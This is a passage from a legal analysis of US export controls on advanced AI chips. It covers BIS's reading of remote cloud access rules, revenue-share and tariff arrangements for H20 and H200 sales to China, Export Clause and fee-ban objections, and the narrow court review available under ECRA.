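BIS also maintains that some rentals needed a license long before November 2026. It cites section 744.23 of the EAR, as amended by a BIS rule that took effect on November 17, 2023. That rule barred anyone from supplying advanced chips to other countries without a license if the chips were "for" a company headquartered in a restricted country. According to WilmerHale, BIS now says that chips are for such a company if it buys them or remotely uses more than half of the data center's total computing power.

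The older control and the new one measure different things. Section 744.23, as BIS reads it, depends on a customer's share of a data center, and section 744.24 depends on an absolute amount. Suppose one Shanghai firm rents H100s at four sites:

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Shanghai firm | License under 744.23 (over half) | License under 744.24 (over 12 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | Yes | No |
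| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 500 | No | No |

In the first case, the firm has only about 7.9 million TPP, but it uses most of the site. The 50 percent test as described has no minimum size, so it would apply even to a single server in Bangkok used only by a Shanghai firm.

BIS has a reasonable argument about dedicated facilities. If a Malaysian company with no other business buys 5,000 H100s, installs them in a building and leases the whole building to a Chinese company for five years, it is natural to say the Malaysian company bought the chips for the Chinese company, which gets nearly everything an owner would get. If BIS had to treat the Malaysian company as the only relevant buyer, the 2023 control would be easy to evade.

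The 50 percent figure does not follow from the word "for", since a customer with 45 percent of a site could just as well be the reason that someone built it. The 2023 rule did not expressly state that chips were "for" a company that merely rented computing power, according to National Law Review. A cloud company would also have little reason to look first in section 744.23, because the section's title refers to supercomputers, advanced-node chips and chipmaking equipment.

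BIS also left the earlier cloud guidance in place. After 2023, Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia fairly openly, and data centers were built there to serve them. Lawyers who wrote about the November rule mostly assumed that this had been possible. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls it a "remote access gap", Jones Day writes that BIS was addressing a gap, and A&O Shearman states that restricted-country companies "have been able to" rent such capacity.

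BIS's descriptions of the new rule leave it unclear whether existing controls already covered remote computing. The agency called the rule a "logical extension" of those controls, which suggests that they did not. In its announcement, BIS said the rule would ensure that companies could not get around existing restrictions through remote computing, which could mean either filling a gap in the restrictions or preventing violations of them.

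### The complaint that BIS changed the past

If BIS is right about section 744.23, companies that thought they were operating lawfully may have been in violation since late 2023. BIS says they should report their own violations through a voluntary self-disclosure. National Law Review objects that BIS has in effect created a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

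The new control in section 744.24 governs what operators do with their chips from now on, so it is not retroactive in the strict sense. It does apply to chips they bought years ago, and it may ruin the business plans for which they bought them. The complaint about retroactivity concerns section 744.23, under which BIS is judging conduct that is already over.

The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency generally can't make a new rule for past conduct unless Congress expressly allows it. BIS therefore has to present the 50 percent test as an explanation of what the 2023 rule always meant. Agencies may clarify their rules, and the word "for" in that rule is vague enough to need clarifying. This position is harder to defend if BIS seeks penalties. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a new agency reading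 that would have imposed heavy liability for past conduct, partly because the agency had long done nothing about an open industry practice.

The companies most at risk are suppliers that knew the facts, because the EAR's knowledge standard doesn't require knowing the law. A supplier that shipped servers to a site in Johor in 2024, aware that one Chinese company would use most of the site, can't defend itself by saying it had never heard of the 50 percent test. It can argue that BIS gave no fair warning. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million on a $100 million order, and the government has until 2029 to bring a case over a 2024 sale. Criminal liability is unlikely because prosecutors would have to prove a willful violation.

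A voluntary disclosure can reduce a penalty, but it gives BIS evidence and makes it harder for the company to argue later that it broke no rule. A company that stays silent keeps that argument but risks BIS learning of the deal from another party, such as the data center or the customer's bank. Suppliers that need BIS licenses for their other business have an extra reason to cooperate.

### The Remote Access Security Act

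Congress has considered settling the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let the government control remote access to items as well as their export, reexport and in-country transfer. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The Senate has not passed it.

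The bill would give BIS a clearer legal basis for what it already does and let it do more. BIS would no longer have to show that a new customer changes a chip's end use, because the access itself would need permission. It could require licenses for arrangements that began years ago and never changed, where the present rule is weakest. The power also would not have to depend on a chip having left the country, so BIS might be able to regulate rentals of chips in Virginia, depending on how Congress defined access.

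BIS supported the bill. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the statute, and notes that Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority under ECRA. Challengers will cite these facts alongside the 2009 advice. For years BIS told companies that the service was outside its rules, then asked Congress for power over remote access, and issued a rule anyway when the Senate did not act. Challengers can cite *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's claim to authority over tobacco, partly because the agency had for decades denied having that power while Congress legislated on the same assumption. Congress passed ECRA nine years after the cloud advice and kept BIS's regulations in force.

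The comparison is not exact, because Congress had passed several laws specifically about tobacco, but ECRA does not address cloud computing. The Supreme Court has also declined to treat an agency's request for legislation as an admission that it lacks authority, reasoning in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950) that agencies should feel free to ask Congress for laws that would avoid litigation. BIS can say that it wanted the bill for certainty, or for the additional power over services. The Senate's inaction proves little, since bills fail for many reasons, and the House's opinion in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

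In a legal challenge, the agency's support for the bill would therefore hurt some of its claims more than others. It hardly affects the license requirement for new shipments, which BIS could justify without any power over remote access. It weakens the claim that an existing rental needs a license even though nothing about the rental has changed, because that amounts to claiming power over remote access. It most damages the 50 percent reading of section 744.23. If BIS believed in 2023 that its rules already covered the largest rentals, it had good reason to say so while it was asking Congress to cover them, and companies could then have stopped those rentals.

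The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but the defense bill now before Congress has its own provisions on overseas data centers.

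## Licenses granted on conditions, including payments

Because BIS can refuse a license, it can also ask for something in return for granting one. ECRA lets the Secretary of Commerce attach conditions to licenses and does not list which conditions are allowed. Most conditions on chip licenses concern security, such as who may use the chips and how the buyer will guard them. Since August 2025 the government has also asked for money and for investment in the United States. Requests for money raise two legal problems that security conditions don't, because ECRA bans fees for license applications and the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

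### The 15 percent share

In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia from shipping the H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers. It reversed course after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, Cameron (2026) writes in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the deal as a model for other companies wanting to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

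Officials had not put the 15 percent payment into legal form when Nvidia reported its results at the end of August. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said the government had granted H20 licenses that month but it had not yet shipped anything under them. Nvidia also warned that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

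By October 26, 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under these licenses, according to Game Industry Library (2025), so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million. The government apparently never published a rule on the share. In December, President Trump announced a new arrangement for the H200 with a 25 percent payment, and this time the government created a legal structure for it.

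### The fee ban

Section 4815(c) of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2023) prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. A $500 filing fee would clearly be illegal. The government could argue that a revenue share is different, because a company owes nothing for applying and pays only if it makes sales. Congress also left "issuance" out of the list, so a charge for using a license might fall outside the ban.

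That reading would oddly bar BIS from charging $500 to read an application but let it charge $500 million to approve one. The phrase "in connection with" is broad, and considering an application naturally includes deciding it. If officials approved the H20 licenses because Nvidia and AMD had promised to pay, the payment was connected with that decision. The government's better defense is that it charged nothing, because it only expected payment and the companies were free to refuse. But a company that needs BIS's approval for its next order has little freedom to refuse.

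Even without the fee ban, an agency would need authority from Congress to raise money, and ECRA grants none beyond the general power to set conditions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to impose tariffs. A challenger could argue by analogy that a power to license exports doesn't include a power to charge for them.

### The Export Clause

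Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates insisted on this clause in 1787 because they feared that a Northern majority in Congress would tax their tobacco and rice. The clause limits Congress, so Congress could not authorize BIS to tax exports.

The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM sought a refund of a 4 percent federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers to cover its products on their way abroad. The tax also applied to other kinds of insurance, so it did not single out exports. The Court still ruled for IBM, holding that the clause prohibits even a general tax when it falls on goods in the course of export. It relied on a 1915 decision that treated a tax on insuring exports as a tax on the exports themselves.

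*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) concerned the Harbor Maintenance Tax, a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports. The government defended it as a user fee because the money paid for dredging and upkeep. A unanimous Court accepted that the government may charge exporters for services but required that the charge fairly match their use of those services. A charge based on cargo value fails that test because the value of a ship's cargo doesn't determine how much dredging the ship needs.

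A charge of 15 percent of revenue would fail the *U.S. Shoe* test because the cost of reviewing a license doesn't rise with the price of the chips. The government would have to argue that the payment was voluntary and therefore not a tax. But the Supreme Court has held, mostly in cases about land-use permits, that officials can't make someone give up a constitutional protection in exchange for a permit, even one they could have refused. A company's agreement to pay also doesn't normally remove a limit on Congress's taxing power.

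However, the Export Clause covers only articles exported "from any State". Taiwanese factories made the H20s, and if Nvidia shipped them from Taiwan to China, they never left an American state and the clause arguably didn't protect them. ECRA's fee ban applies to applications for reexports as well as exports, so it was a more reliable obstacle to the 2025 revenue share than the Constitution.

### The conditions on H200 sales to China

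The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for reexports, so a company must import foreign-made chips into the United States before it can export them to China (Pillsbury, 2026). In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

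To get case-by-case review, an applicant has to certify several things and supply evidence for some of them:

- **Supply.** The exports won't delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States, and they won't divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- **Quantity.** The computing power sold to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what the company has shipped of the same chip for use in the United States since it came on the market.
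- **Testing.** An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States will check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample that it chooses itself.
- **Buyers and users.** The chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and the buyer screens its customers, protects its site and discloses remote users from China and seven other countries.

The quantity limit favors chips that sell well in the United States. A company that has sold 400,000 units of a chip to American users can send up to 200,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, has no American sales, so its limit under this formula is zero.

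The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs a security reason for the supply and quantity conditions. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government restrict exports to protect the economy from an excessive drain of scarce goods, but Congress left that purpose out of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). BIS argues that the conditions keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That reason fits ECRA's concern with technological leadership better than simply putting American customers first would.

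The conditions also let BIS influence conduct that it can't easily regulate directly. A Chinese buyer that rents out its H200s may transfer the weights of models trained on them only to users named in the application, unless BIS agrees to others. BIS abandoned its general control on model weights in November 2026, but this condition doesn't depend on that control because the buyer accepts it in order to get the chips.

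By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese-linked companies across 21 applications, according to a House committee disclosure reported in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The applicants had asked for more than 3.4 million. If all the approved chips went to China, the quantity limit would require American customers to have received at least 1.76 million of the same models.

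Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. The Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military, but that alone doesn't disqualify them under the January rule's ban on military buyers, because the rule uses BIS's own definition of a military end user.

The license conditions rely heavily on promises companies make before export. Applicants don't have to certify that they will inspect the chips after delivery. Asianet Newsable's *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal* reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, knew of no such checks on H200s in China. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its shipments were legal, limited in volume and subject to strict conditions.

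### The tariff on the way through

On January 14, 2026, the day before the H200 rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on certain AI chips. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The Secretary of Commerce can exempt other uses that strengthen the American supply chain.

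Because of these exemptions, the duty applies almost entirely to chips that will leave the country. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes it as a tariff on semiconductors "not intended for use in the United States". Baker McKenzie (2026) concludes that the rule and the proclamation together carry out Trump's December promise to allow H200 sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

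Suppose Nvidia has a license to sell 1,000 H200s to a company in Shenzhen. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, and Nvidia flies them to California. No exemption covers chips bound for China, so the importer pays a duty of 25 percent of their customs value. If that value is $20,000 a chip, the duty is $5 million. A laboratory tests a sample, Nvidia files the certificate with BIS, and the chips leave for Shenzhen.

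Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules out this refund, known as drawback. The importer therefore bears the duty even if the sale in China falls through. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. If those chips passed through the United States as required, the government has already collected the duty on them.

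The 25 percent duty can be less than 25 percent of revenue, because customs normally values goods at the price in the sale that brings them into the country, which can be lower than the price the final customer pays. If Nvidia declares a value of $20,000 for a chip and sells it for $25,000, the duty is $5,000, or 20 percent of the sale price.

The tariff and the license rule also cover different chips. Covington (2026) calls their technical limits similar but not identical. The tariff applies only within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, which fit the H200 and the MI325X:

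| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | License policy for exports from the US to China | 25 percent tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | No |

An exporter could therefore seek a license to send H100s to China without owing this tariff.

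H200 exporters may also have ways to avoid the duty. Pillsbury notes that companies can sometimes import goods duty-free for testing if they post a bond and export the goods within a set time. Exporters might also use a foreign trade zone, where companies can hold imported goods without paying duty until the goods enter the American market. BIS requires the laboratory to test in US customs territory, which doesn't include these zones. But the laboratory needs only a sample, so an exporter might try to bring a few chips into customs territory and ship the rest abroad from the zone.

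BIS could block such routes by making payment of the duty a condition of the license. The January rule contains no such condition and doesn't mention the tariff. Adding one would make the payment look much more like a charge for a license, which the fee ban prohibits.

The tariff probably raised little at first. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the duty was 25 percent of that amount, it came to $600 million. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

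### Whether the tariff is a tax on exports

Formally, the duty is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Importers owe it when the chips enter the country, regardless of where the chips go later. An American buyer whose use fell outside the exemptions would also owe it.

The government can also cite *Nufarm America's v. United States* (2008). US Customs charged duty on chemicals that a company had brought into the country under temporary bonds, processed and exported to Canada. The company argued that the charge was a tax on exports, but a federal appeals court treated it as an import duty, even though the company would not have owed it if it had exported the goods to most other countries.

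Exporters would answer that the government created the import in order to tax it. There is no commercial reason to send chips made in Taiwan for a customer in Shenzhen through California. They go there because BIS would otherwise presume that the license should be denied. The President then taxes them on arrival, exempts nearly everyone who will use the same chips in the United States, and refuses to refund the tax when they leave. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said the Export Clause covers duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". The tax on chips bound for China fits that description well. Because the chips leave from an American state, they also meet the territorial requirement, which H20s shipped directly from Taiwan may not have met.

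The history of the tariff helps the exporters' case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds, that Huang offered 15 percent and that they settled on 25 percent. According to Cameron's account of the transcript, Huang described a licensing mechanism that allowed the exports in return for payment to the government. According to The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks said that Teter had warned Nvidia there was "no legal or constitutional way" simply to hand over profits, and that the administration then came up with the tariff as a workaround. Meeks is a critic of the deal and was paraphrasing what Teter had said behind closed doors.

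A court would probably uphold the tariff under the Export Clause if it looked only at the proclamation, but it could easily strike the tariff down if it also considered the BIS rule. In *Nufarm*, the importer brought the chemicals to the United States for its own business reasons, not because the government required it. *IBM* also favors the exporters, because the Court looked at where a tax fell and did not treat its general wording as sufficient.

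The fee ban is a weaker argument against the tariff than against the revenue share. Customs collects the duty under a separate statute, and an importer can owe it without applying for a license. Huang's testimony connects the payment to the licenses, but a court might hesitate to call a tariff a "fee" under ECRA.

Section 232 raises a different objection, because the President may use it only against imports that threaten national security. It is hard to see how chips that soon leave for China increase American dependence on foreign supplies. Trump says AI chip imports are a threat when they do not contribute to building the American supply chain. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the Commerce Department had not released the investigation report behind this finding. The Supreme Court gave the President broad discretion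 under Section 232 in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), when it upheld fees on imported oil, but those fees were meant to reduce the country's use of foreign oil. It is less clear what the chip tariff is meant to reduce, since BIS's rule requires the chips to be imported.

### Investment in exchange for chips

The withdrawn March 2026 draft might have required the largest foreign buyers to make investments, a condition that avoids most of these problems. A buyer that builds a factory in Ohio still owns the factory, so it has not paid the government a tax or fee. The Export Clause and the fee ban would be weak grounds for challenging such a requirement unless the money went to the Treasury or a government-controlled fund.

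ECRA's purposes are a more serious limit. Building a warehouse in Ohio doesn't make a French data-center company less likely to let its chips reach China, so the investment doesn't reduce the risk that justifies the license requirement. The government could reply that the goals in ECRA's policy statement include American leadership in technology and manufacturing, and that attracting investment is part of foreign policy. If a court accepted that argument, BIS could use export licenses to demand almost any economic concession.

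The government has a better argument if the investment must go into American data centers. Part of the security case for the controls is that most of the world's AI computing power should stay in the United States and allied countries. A buyer who adds as much computing power in the United States as abroad directly serves that aim.

The United States made such a bargain with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. The White House announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The Emirati government would also bring its national security rules closer to American ones and guard against the diversion of US technology, according to the announcement. That October, the press reported that the Commerce Department had begun approving Nvidia exports for American companies' projects in the UAE, after the Emiratis presented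 plans for matching investments.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales to two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, that is 1.89 billion TPP per company, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for an entire middle-tier country was less than half that.

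The UAE terms are easier to defend than the payments by Nvidia and AMD. The UAE's promise was part of an agreement between governments, which gives BIS a plausible foreign policy purpose, and the exporters pay nothing to the Treasury. The agreement may be difficult to enforce in court, but the US government can withhold later approvals if the UAE breaks its promise. The standing permission that G42 received under the July 2026 rule expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts, which gives the US government a chance to renegotiate.

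### Who could sue

Nobody appears to have challenged the revenue share, the H200 rule or the chip tariff in court. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest complaint, but they agreed to the payments and depend on BIS for other licenses. Suing would also risk an arrangement that earned Nvidia $2.4 billion in one quarter, although that risk matters less now that the shipments have stopped.

The revenue share would be hard to challenge in court because there is no published text to strike down. A company could have refused to pay and sued if BIS then revoked its licenses, but ECRA limits court review of such decisions. The tariff doesn't have that protection. The importer that paid the duty can challenge the tax, without challenging BIS's licensing decisions, by seeking a refund in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York that hears customs cases. U.S. Shoe began its successful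 case there.

Other potential plaintiffs are in a weaker position. A Chinese buyer may have paid more because of the tariff, but customs law generally gives the refund claim to the importer. An American company competing with China for scarce chips could complain that the sales cause delays, but it would need to establish standing, the right to bring a case.

Importers generally have two years to bring a constitutional challenge to a duty. The tariff took effect on January 15, 2026, so Nvidia and AMD should have until at least January 2028 to bring one.

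## What a court can review

Congress has ruled out the usual way of challenging an agency's rule in court when the rule is an export control. Suppose a data-center company in Oslo rents 1,000 H100s to a firm in Shanghai and decides to challenge BIS instead of applying for a license by February 17, 2027. It believes Congress never gave BIS power over rented computing. If almost any other agency had made the rule, the company could ask a federal judge to decide what the statute means and to throw out the rule if the agency had misread it. Because this rule is an export control, the company has to find another way to challenge it.

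### What Congress took away

Companies normally sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised" under ECRA from most of the APA.

| APA section | What it normally requires | Does it apply under ECRA? |
|---|---|---|
| 552 | Publish rules and general interpretations; release records on request | Yes, because section 4821 does not list it |
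| 553 | Propose a rule, take comments and respond to them | No |
| 554–557 | Hold a formal hearing where a statute calls for one | Only for penalties |
| 558 | Warn license holders and let them comply before withdrawing a license | No |
| 701–706 | Let injured parties sue, and let courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary action | No |

Losing the comment period has a limited effect, because the APA has its own exception for foreign affairs functions and BIS often asks for comments anyway, as it did with the Remote Access Rule. But these comments carry less legal weight, because BIS can ignore a serious objection without the risk other agencies normally face of losing the rule in court.

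The loss of sections 701 to 706 matters much more, because section 706 lets a judge set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, that standard requires an agency to give sensible reasons, stick to the evidence and consider people who relied on its earlier position. The Remote Access Rule would be vulnerable to such a challenge. BIS described its standard for adding countries in two different ways, the import figures explain why it added Malaysia but not why it added Brazil, and companies had relied on its cloud guidance since 2009. Under ECRA, none of these objections is enough to win a case.

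Congress wrote a nearly identical exemption into the 1979 Export Administration Act. The National Academies noted that the Act was the only major export control statute to shield the Commerce Department from APA review in this way. Unlike section 4821, however, the 1979 Act stated that Congress intended the public to take part in making the rules.

The APA exemption covers only ECRA. If a court struck down part of the chip controls and the President restored it under IEEPA, the older emergency law, challengers could sue under the APA. One of the judges who blocked the TikTok restrictions in 2020 found that the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily as well as beyond its powers under IEEPA.

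### What remains

A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that if Congress wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims, it must make that intent clear, and section 4821 mentions only the APA. But a claim that BIS exceeded its statutory powers is not automatically a constitutional claim, because the Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not, for that reason alone, violate the Constitution.

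Unlike an American server maker, the Oslo company would also have no rights under the US Constitution, because the Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have none.

A challenger could argue that Congress gave the President too much power with too little guidance, but courts have rejected that argument for decades. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to two countries at war. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a criminal case under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a federal appeals court upheld the Act despite its limits on court review, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Secretary of Commerce had exceeded his authority under the Act.

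A company can also defend itself if BIS tries to penalize it. Section 4821 makes an exception for civil penalties, which BIS may impose only after giving the company notice and the chance of a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within an agency. The exception restores the APA's hearing rules but does not clearly restore its rules on court review, so it is uncertain how closely a court would examine the penalty. The company could also cite *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) to demand a jury trial, which the Supreme Court required in that case for securities-fraud penalties. The government would answer that Congress may leave disputes over foreign commerce to agencies.

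The remaining option is ultra vires review, from the Latin for "beyond the powers". Courts used it before the APA existed, and it lets a judge stop officials who plainly act outside the law even if no statute authorizes the lawsuit. The Oslo company would have to rely on this kind of review to argue that BIS misread ECRA.

### FedEx and the textile mill

In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government in two ultra vires cases about ECRA.

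The delivery company FedEx brought the first. In 2017 BIS accused it of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts without the required licenses to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the Entity List. BIS faulted FedEx's screening software, which flagged a shipment only if the recipient's name exactly matched a name on the list. FedEx, which had already paid $370,000 over six earlier charges, paid $500,000 to settle and gave up its right to contest the settlement. It then sued to challenge the legal theory behind both cases, that a carrier can be liable for "aiding and abetting" an export violation it knew nothing about.

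Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, wrote that an ultra vires claim can succeed only if:

1. Congress has not expressly ruled out all court review.
2. The challenger has no other way to get the claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

The government did not dispute the first two points. FedEx argued that the third should be easier to meet under ECRA because Congress had withdrawn only APA review. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would have given FedEx much the same lawsuit that Congress had barred.

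FedEx lost on the third point. Congress required willfulness for criminal penalties and knowledge for some civil violations, but it required neither for aiding and abetting. Commerce had dropped the word "knowingly" from its regulation in the 1980s, and Congress kept that regulation in force when it passed ECRA. The court added that it owes the executive branch special deference on national security and foreign policy. One of the three judges agreed only with the result.

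Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, brought the second case. Commerce had put it on the Entity List for using forced labor, which the mill denied. ECRA requires the Secretary to list foreign persons who threaten US security or foreign policy under one paragraph of its policy statement, and that paragraph covers weapons, terrorism, military programs and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph, so the mill argued that Commerce could not list a company for abusing them.

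Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, relied on the last of the Secretary's 16 tasks, a catch-all power to take other necessary action that no law prohibits. Protecting human rights is one of the statute's purposes, and nothing barred the Secretary from using the Entity List for it. The company's lawyers had conceded that Commerce could probably have set up a separate list of human-rights abusers.

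Katsas accepted that the mill's arguments can help resolve close cases in ordinary review. One argument was that when a statute mentions one thing, it implicitly excludes others. He wrote that such an inference does not amount to a clear prohibition.

The court also doubted that ultra vires review covers an agency's violation of its own regulations, which would weaken any claim that BIS misapplied, say, its own definition of an end user. It refused to examine the facts behind the listing, so a seller could not ask the court to decide whether Thailand has a smuggling problem.

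The third part concerns pending legislation. Both houses of Congress had passed versions of a bill that would have added human-rights abuses to the paragraph about the list, and the mill argued that the bill would be pointless if Commerce already had the power. The court answered that a bill can settle a dispute without changing the law, and that a later Congress's actions are not a proper guide to what an earlier one meant. The government can make the same argument about the Remote Access Security Act. In the D.C. Circuit, BIS's support for that bill would do little to help a challenger who has to show a clear prohibition.

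### What the Supreme Court added in 2025

Other courts did not have to follow these decisions, and at least one was more generous to challengers. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit cancelled a federal license for a nuclear waste site in West Texas. The State of Texas and a local landowner could not sue under the ordinary review statute because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. The court still allowed them to claim that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted ultra vires.

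The Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that challengers often present an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim, which is largely why such claims rarely succeed. The claim is available only if an agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition. The three dissenters did not adopt the Fifth Circuit's ultra vires theory either. A company that sues over chip controls in Texas can no longer expect an easier test.

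The Supreme Court's second reason for refusing ultra vires review was that both the landowner and Texas had another route to court. The landowner had asked to join the licensing proceeding and, when the Commission refused, challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit and lost. Texas never asked to join. This reasoning may give the government a new argument under ECRA. In the FedEx case, the government accepted that the company had no other route, but it could now argue that a company should wait for a penalty case and raise its objections there. A challenger could reply that it would have to break the rule first, which the Supreme Court has been reluctant to require, for example in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a challenge to an accounting regulator.

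### Loper Bright

From 1984 to 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has held it consistently.

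*Loper Bright* ought to help opponents of the Remote Access Rule, because BIS's 2009 cloud guidance still stood when Congress passed ECRA, while the opposite view is recent. But the Court based *Loper Bright* on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to actions under ECRA. The D.C. Circuit had already held that ultra vires review is more favorable to agencies than *Chevron* was. Now that *Chevron* is gone, the difference between suing BIS and suing most other agencies is larger than it was in 2022.

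A later case shows how much the standard of review can matter. The Department of Agriculture fined Amazon $1 million because foreign sellers had used its warehouses to import banned plant and animal products. The laws in question punish those who "aid, abet, cause, or induce" such imports, in words close to ECRA's. The Department argued that Amazon's state of mind was irrelevant, as BIS had argued against FedEx. According to Reed Smith's *Regulatory Enforcement After Loper Bright*, the Department had apparently read the phrase this way before. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit set the fine aside because this kind of liability generally requires conscious participation. The court could use ordinary review and ask whether the Department was right, whereas in FedEx's case it asked only whether BIS was flagrantly wrong. The two statutes differ, so ordinary review might not have helped FedEx.

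The deference in the FedEx case probably survives *Loper Bright*, because it came from older decisions on foreign policy and not from *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* may still have some indirect influence, since a challenger could argue that courts should respect the President's judgment about dangers abroad but not his reading of an ordinary phrase such as "in-country transfer".

### The tariff case

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and put tariffs on imports from almost every trading partner. Small businesses and several states sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the ruling ended two sets of tariffs, including those on Canada,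 Mexico and China.

IEEPA lets the President "regulate" importation. According to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the core of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion is that a power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. IEEPA's list of powers includes blocking, prohibiting and compelling, but does not mention raising money.

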